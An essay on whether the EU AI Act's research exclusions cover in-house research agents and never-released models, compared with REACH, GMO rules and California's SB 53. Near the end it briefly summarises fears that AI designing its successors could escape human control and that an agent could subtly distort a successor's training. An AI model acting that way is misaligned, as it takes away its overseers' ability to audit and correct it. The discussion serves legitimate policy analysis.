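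A laboratory and a regulator can both appeal to the Act's purpose, because the aims in Article 1 include both "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. The regulator has a more specific argument in recital 110, which, as Pistillo notes, mentions models "training other models" among the possible sources of systemic risk. The legislature evidently had this danger in mind, and much of it can arise before the model doing the training is released.

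The laboratory can answer by citing Article 1. In the text that Eduverse reproduces, the article says the Act lays down rules for the placing on the market, putting into service and use of AI systems, but only for the placing on the market of general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) makes the same distinction, so the omission of internal use looks less like an accident.

*Confédération paysanne* (2018) shows that the Court may read an old exemption more narrowly than its wording suggests when new technology emerges. EU law exempted organisms produced by mutagenesis, which alters genes without inserting foreign DNA, from its rules on genetically modified organisms. The exemption did not expressly distinguish older techniques from newer ones, but the Court relied on a recital and the law's protective aims to confine it to techniques with a long safety record.

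A court could reason similarly about AI. The legislature wrote an exclusion for people developing AI, and a regulator could argue that it should not automatically extend to AI that develops AI. The comparison supports using recital 25 to keep research agents within the Act, but gives weaker support for using recital 97 to bring in unreleased models. The recital in the mutagenesis case narrowed an exemption, whereas recital 97 would be used to treat a model as placed on the market when the articles do not clearly treat it that way. The Court held in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), which Pistillo cites, that a recital cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to an article's wording.

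The principle of legal certainty has some force here because the fines are large. Besides the fines for model providers, Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

A regulator can argue that a company has put its research agents into service, because Article 3(11) defines that term to include supply "for own use". The line between a trial and service is vague, but an agent that writes most of a company's code is clearly in service. The legal basis for fining the provider of an unreleased model is much less clear, since it depends largely on a recital.

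Legal uncertainty does not always prevent a fine. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court upheld fines against a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels without trading in the products concerned. It argued that nobody could have known the ban on cartels applied to a firm like it. The Court disagreed, partly because professional firms can be expected to take legal advice about the risks of their business. A leading AI laboratory has lawyers who can give such advice, and the Commission warned in its July 2025 guidelines that some internal uses can count as placing a model on the market.

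The European Commission says the guidelines provide "legal certainty to providers", but they do not bind the courts. A court could accept, for the future, the Commission's reading of when the duties begin and still annul a laboratory's fine for earlier conduct because the rule had been too unclear.

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint". The Court of Justice applied it in *Commission v Hungary* (2020), finding that restrictions on foreign universities, which had affected the Central European University in Budapest, infringed academic freedom. It is less clear how much Article 13 protects a company's secret product research, although its wording does not limit scientific research to universities.

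Article 52 of the Charter allows proportionate limits on such rights. A duty to document a model or assess its risks interferes with research much less than an order to stop using the model, so Article 13 would be a stronger argument against the order. Article 13 also gives courts a reason to protect the researchers in Case D, who train a small model for one interpretability experiment, but it lends less support to a laboratory's claim that software its whole staff relies on every day has never been put into service.

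Together, these principles favour the system reading. It gives effect to the words "for own use", leaves trials unaffected and does not depend on recital 97 to create duties. A court that gave more weight to the Act's protective purpose could adopt the system-and-model reading, especially for models with systemic risk. The release-only reading is the hardest to defend because it gives "for own use" almost no effect.

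### What could stay outside indefinitely

A laboratory can keep training models, testing each one on isolated machines and then discarding it, for as long as it likes. Article 2(8) would exclude this work from the Act on all three readings. The drawback is that the laboratory could study its agents but could not rely on them to build anything.

AI that the laboratory develops and uses solely for science can also stay outside the Act permanently on all three readings, because Article 2(6) still applies after the AI goes into service. An institute could run experiments like the one in Case D for decades. If a court accepted the broad reading of "scientific research", a line of models used only for in-house AI research might qualify too. This would be the widest permanent exclusion available to a laboratory with staff in the Union.

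Under all three readings, the Act does not apply to an American laboratory's research agents if the laboratory keeps the agents, their users and their output outside the Union and never releases the underlying models there. The agents are then outside the Act's territorial scope, whether or not their work counts as research.

Agents that staff in the Union use every day on commercial research can stay excluded for good only under the release-only reading or with a ruling that running an agent is itself part of developing its successor. A never-released model inside those agents is more likely to stay excluded, because it could avoid the duties for general-purpose models under the system reading too, as long as the laboratory kept it from customers and did not sell a version close enough to count as the same model.

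## How other laws limit research exemptions and how the EU could settle the question

EU law limits research exemptions more tightly in some other fields. Chemicals law puts a time limit on its exemption for product research, and the rules on genetically modified micro-organisms apply inside the laboratory from the first experiment. A California AI law expressly covers companies' internal use of their most capable models. Each of these approaches offers a way to deal with a model that a laboratory uses every day but never releases.

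### REACH and the five-year limit

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must normally register it and supply data on its hazards and uses. Article 9, reproduced in the UK's legislation archive as *Exemption from the general obligation to register* (2016), exempts product-oriented research from registration for five years. The company may work alone or with customers it has listed, may use only as much of the substance as the research requires, and must notify the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).

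Under Article 9(4), ECHA can impose conditions, such as that only the listed customers' staff handle the substance, that the public never receives it, and that the company collects what is left for disposal when the exemption ends. A company that needs more than five years can request an extension, but ECHA's *PPORD assessment process* (2022) requires a research and development programme to support the request. Article 9(7) limits the extension to five more years, or ten if the substance is used only to develop medicines or never goes on the market.

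In Case B, where research agents run on a new model for five months before its release, a similar rule would require only a notification at the start. In Case C, where the laboratory never releases the model, the exemption could last fifteen years, far longer than a leading laboratory is likely to keep using one model, and each new model would start a new period. A deadline of a few months would affect Case C more, but it could also affect slow academic projects.

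The notification would probably matter more than the deadline, because a regulator would learn that the in-house model existed. The research programme could also help with agents that a laboratory describes as permanently "under test", since the laboratory would have to explain what it still needed to find out.

The limit on quantity is hard to apply to AI. Chemical companies can weigh a substance in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for measuring research agents. OpenAI has counted its agents' running time, while Anthropic has counted how many agents were working at once. Computation is easier to measure, but the same amount can produce more research as models improve. Disposal also differs, because a company can collect leftover chemicals, but deleting a model does not remove its influence on the successors it helped to build.

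### Genetically modified micro-organisms and risk classes

Directive 2009/41/EC covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, which means working with them behind barriers that limit their contact with people and the environment. It has no general exemption for research, so a university that inserts a gene into bacteria has duties under it, as does a factory that grows modified bacteria to make insulin. A separate directive covers releasing modified organisms into the environment and selling them.

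Before starting, the user must assess the risk and assign the work to one of four classes, from negligible risk in class 1 to high risk in class 4. The class determines the containment measures. Once a laboratory has notified the authorities of its premises, it can start further class 1 work without another notification. It must notify them of class 2 work, and it needs their consent for classes 3 and 4. If the premises already meet the requirements for work of that class, the authorities have 45 days to decide whether to consent. Otherwise they have 90 days.

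The EU used to classify this work partly by its purpose. The original 1990 directive treated small-scale teaching and research differently from other operations, but a 1998 amendment replaced that division with the four risk classes.

Applied to AI, this approach would treat Cases B and C alike, because the risk of running the agents does not depend on whether the laboratory later sells the model. The laboratory would have to classify the work before giving the agents access to its code. If the work fell into a high-risk class, a 90-day wait for consent would take up more than half of the five months in Case B. The small interpretability model in Case D would presumably fall into the lowest class and could go ahead with little delay.

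Biologists can often base the classification on what they know about the original organism and the inserted gene. AI researchers have no comparable set of accepted risk classes, and they may discover what a model can do only after training it.

Containment also works less well for research agents than for modified bacteria. The bacteria can make insulin inside a sealed tank, and the manufacturer purifies the insulin before selling it. A research agent has to change software that other people use, and the code it writes becomes part of the successor's training. Isolating the agent would not stop a flaw in that code from reaching customers.

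### California's reports on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. One clause, which Pistillo quotes, requires these developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

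The developers must publish a framework that explains how they do this, including how they review the risks before using a model extensively in-house. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer may set a different reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

Under the three-month schedule, the laboratory in Case B would normally have to send one summary before releasing the model. In Case C, the laboratory would have to keep reporting for as long as it used the model. Both duties would apply whether or not internal use counts as placing the model on the market. That question is the main obstacle to applying the AI Act's model duties to Case C.

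SB 53's weakness is that the developer carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself. The state cannot refuse permission for the research, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An agent that subtly distorted a successor model's training might not pose such a risk.

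The EU could not simply copy the law, because many of the companies concerned are based in California, whereas the AI Act reaches them mainly through what they sell or use in the Union. But the EU could require any company that sells a highly capable general-purpose model in the Union to report on the internal use of all its models, including those it keeps in San Francisco. The laboratory in Case C could not then avoid reporting by withholding its best model from the European market.

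### The guidance that the Commission has promised

The Commission could clarify the present rules without new legislation. Its *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), published on 30 January, announced the guidance planned for the year. In the fuller statement that the European Office of Cyprus reposted, the Commission promises to make guidance on the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) "a priority", but the eleven sets of guidelines it lists for 2026 include none on these exemptions.

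The Commission has moved faster on other guidelines. It published its guidance on transparency duties in July 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). It also consulted on the classification of high-risk systems until 23 July, as Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports. As of late 2026, it appears not to have consulted on or published any guidelines on the research exclusions, even in draft.

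Existing guidance therefore covers them only in passing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices favour a narrow interpretation. Osborne Clarke's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge for AI* (2025) describes a Q&A in which the Artificial Intelligence Board and the EU's medical device group explain the research exemption for medical products.

The promised guidance may also focus on medicine, because the Commission's examples are pre-clinical research and the development of medicines and medical devices. A device maker may want to know when it can try an unfinished diagnostic tool in a hospital, while an AI laboratory needs to know when its engineers stop testing an agent and start relying on it, and whether an agent is exempt while it works on a successor. General principles might help both, but medical examples alone would not answer the laboratory's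 questions.

The European Data Protection Board uses six factors, rather than a fixed definition, to clarify the vague term "scientific research". Legal 500 describes this as a contextual assessment. The Commission could likewise list signs that an agent is in service, such as staff relying on its output. A court could still reject the list, and guidelines cannot add duties that the Act lacks.

### A revised Code of Practice

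Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. A revised code could provide for signatories to send a Model Report once a model had been in wide internal use for three months, even if they never planned to release it. The AI Office would then receive a report on the model in Case C as well as on the successors that model helped to build.

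But the code is voluntary, so a company that disliked the new terms could withdraw or refuse to sign. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised, would carry more legal weight. In the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, Marcelin (2026) explains that only these standards give companies a presumption that they comply with the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

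Neither the code nor a standard can change Article 2. If the Act does not cover models that are never released, a company that signs a stricter code takes on extra commitments that its competitors can decline.

### An enforcement decision and the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice can settle what the present text means, but only when a suitable dispute reaches it. For example, the AI Office might investigate a laboratory that had not assessed the risks of an unreleased model, and the Commission might fine the laboratory. The laboratory could challenge the fine in the EU's General Court, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This could take years, and the laboratory might replace the disputed model several times in that period.

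A dispute over information might be an easier test. Suppose the AI Office asked about an in-house model and the laboratory refused to answer, arguing that it was not legally the model's provider. If the Commission fined the laboratory for refusing, the courts might have to decide whether the model was on the market, and the Commission would not first have to prove that the model was dangerous.

A case could also start in a national court. If a laboratory in Berlin built its research agent on another company's model, the AI Office would not normally supervise the agent, so a German authority might order the laboratory to comply with the Act. If the laboratory challenged the order, a German court could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 2(8), and national courts throughout the Union would have to follow the answer.

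Even a ruling that an agent was in service might not decide whether its underlying model was on the market. The laboratory could also avoid a ruling by changing its practices or withdrawing the agent from its European staff.

### Amending the Act

Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can change the exclusions. The European Commission can amend some parts of the Act on its own, such as the list of high-risk uses and the computation threshold for systemic risk, but not Article 2, which contains the exclusions.

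In its 2024 wording, Article 112 requires the Commission to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, with a proposal for amendments where appropriate. It also requires yearly reviews, but these cover the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. AI research may look very different by August 2029. Pistillo quotes OpenAI's goal of having "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, seventeen months before the report is due.

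The Commission can propose an amendment without waiting for the report. It proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the resulting amendment took effect in July 2026. The legislature can therefore act within a year, although that amendment left the research exclusions unchanged.

Two short amendments would settle most of the dispute. The legislature could take recital 25's sentence on AI used to conduct research and put it in Article 2(8), which would confirm that a research agent is not exempt merely because its successor is unreleased. It could also extend Article 2(1)(a) to companies that use their own general-purpose models in the Union, with an exception for training and trials. The model duties would then apply to Case C if staff in the Union used the agents.

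An amendment could equally favour the laboratories, for example by stating that using a model internally never counts as placing it on the market. That would also end the uncertainty and make permanent exclusion from the model duties much easier to obtain.

### The case for wide exclusions

The legislature based the exclusions partly on freedom of science (*Recital 25*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), but legal scholars such as Finck and Kostov doubt that the exclusions protect it well enough. A university group has good reason to worry if it needs legal advice before sharing an experimental model with a collaborator.

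The pharmaceutical industry also favours a wide reading. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, says that AI tools used solely for medicines research and development are exempt from the Act. It argues that most of these tools would not be high-risk anyway, and that other laws already govern how companies develop medicines and obtain approval for them. In *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle*, EFPIA nevertheless asks regulators to clarify the exemption, including how it applies to clinical trials.

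EFPIA's position could help AI laboratories even though it concerns medicines. Drug companies usually develop medicines to sell them, so if the Commission accepted that their research tools qualify under Article 2(6), it would be harder to argue that commercial research can never be scientific. A laboratory could then claim the same exemption for agents used solely to develop AI. The Commission could reply that medicines must pass strict checks before approval and AI models face no comparable process, but Article 2(6) does not mention product approval.

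Small developers have a practical argument for wide exclusions, because they have fewer lawyers and find it harder to keep separate records for research and product work. The European Commission used similar reasoning when it proposed extending some simplified rules for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger "small mid-caps", a change it expected to help another 8,250 firms. The argument is weaker for the duties on models with systemic risk, since few small companies can afford to train such a model.

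Another concern is that stricter rules would drive research out of Europe. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticized overlapping technology rules, including the AI Act, for holding companies back, though it did not focus on the research exclusions. The Act's present scope makes the risk real for AI laboratories. If giving engineers in Dublin access to an agent brings the agent under the Act, a company can avoid this by moving their jobs to San Francisco.

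### The case for narrowing them

Apollo Research interprets Article 2(6) as a selective exception for AI made and used only for science, and rejects the view that it exempts all internal deployment. It is concerned partly because of what the systems do. Pistillo summarises the fear that progress could become explosive once AI plays a large part in designing its successors, and that people could lose the ability to understand, audit or control the result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has called the decision to let AI systems train themselves "the ultimate risk".

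These predictions explain why a rule that begins at release could come too late, although they do not establish what the Act means today. A laboratory's staff may depend on a model for months before its release. The Hugging Face incident is more direct evidence for acting before release.

Companies could also exploit the unclear boundary between science and commerce, a concern Colonna raised in 2023. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* (HealthManagement.org) also warns of misuse. A narrower exclusion would give companies less reason to describe a working agent as an experiment, but it could also bring university projects with commercial partners under the Act unless the legislature protected them separately.

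Supporters of narrower exclusions can also argue that the extra burden would be modest for the largest companies. Pistillo notes that leading laboratories' own safety policies already include thresholds for automated AI research, such as whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Laboratories covered by SB 53 must also report to California on internal use. Sending similar information to the AI Office would take them little work compared with obtaining consent before each project.

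A reporting duty limited to companies that sell highly capable models in the Union would not affect most universities and small developers. It would also give companies no reason to move engineers abroad, because it would apply wherever the engineers worked. A laboratory could avoid the duty only by not selling those models in the Union.
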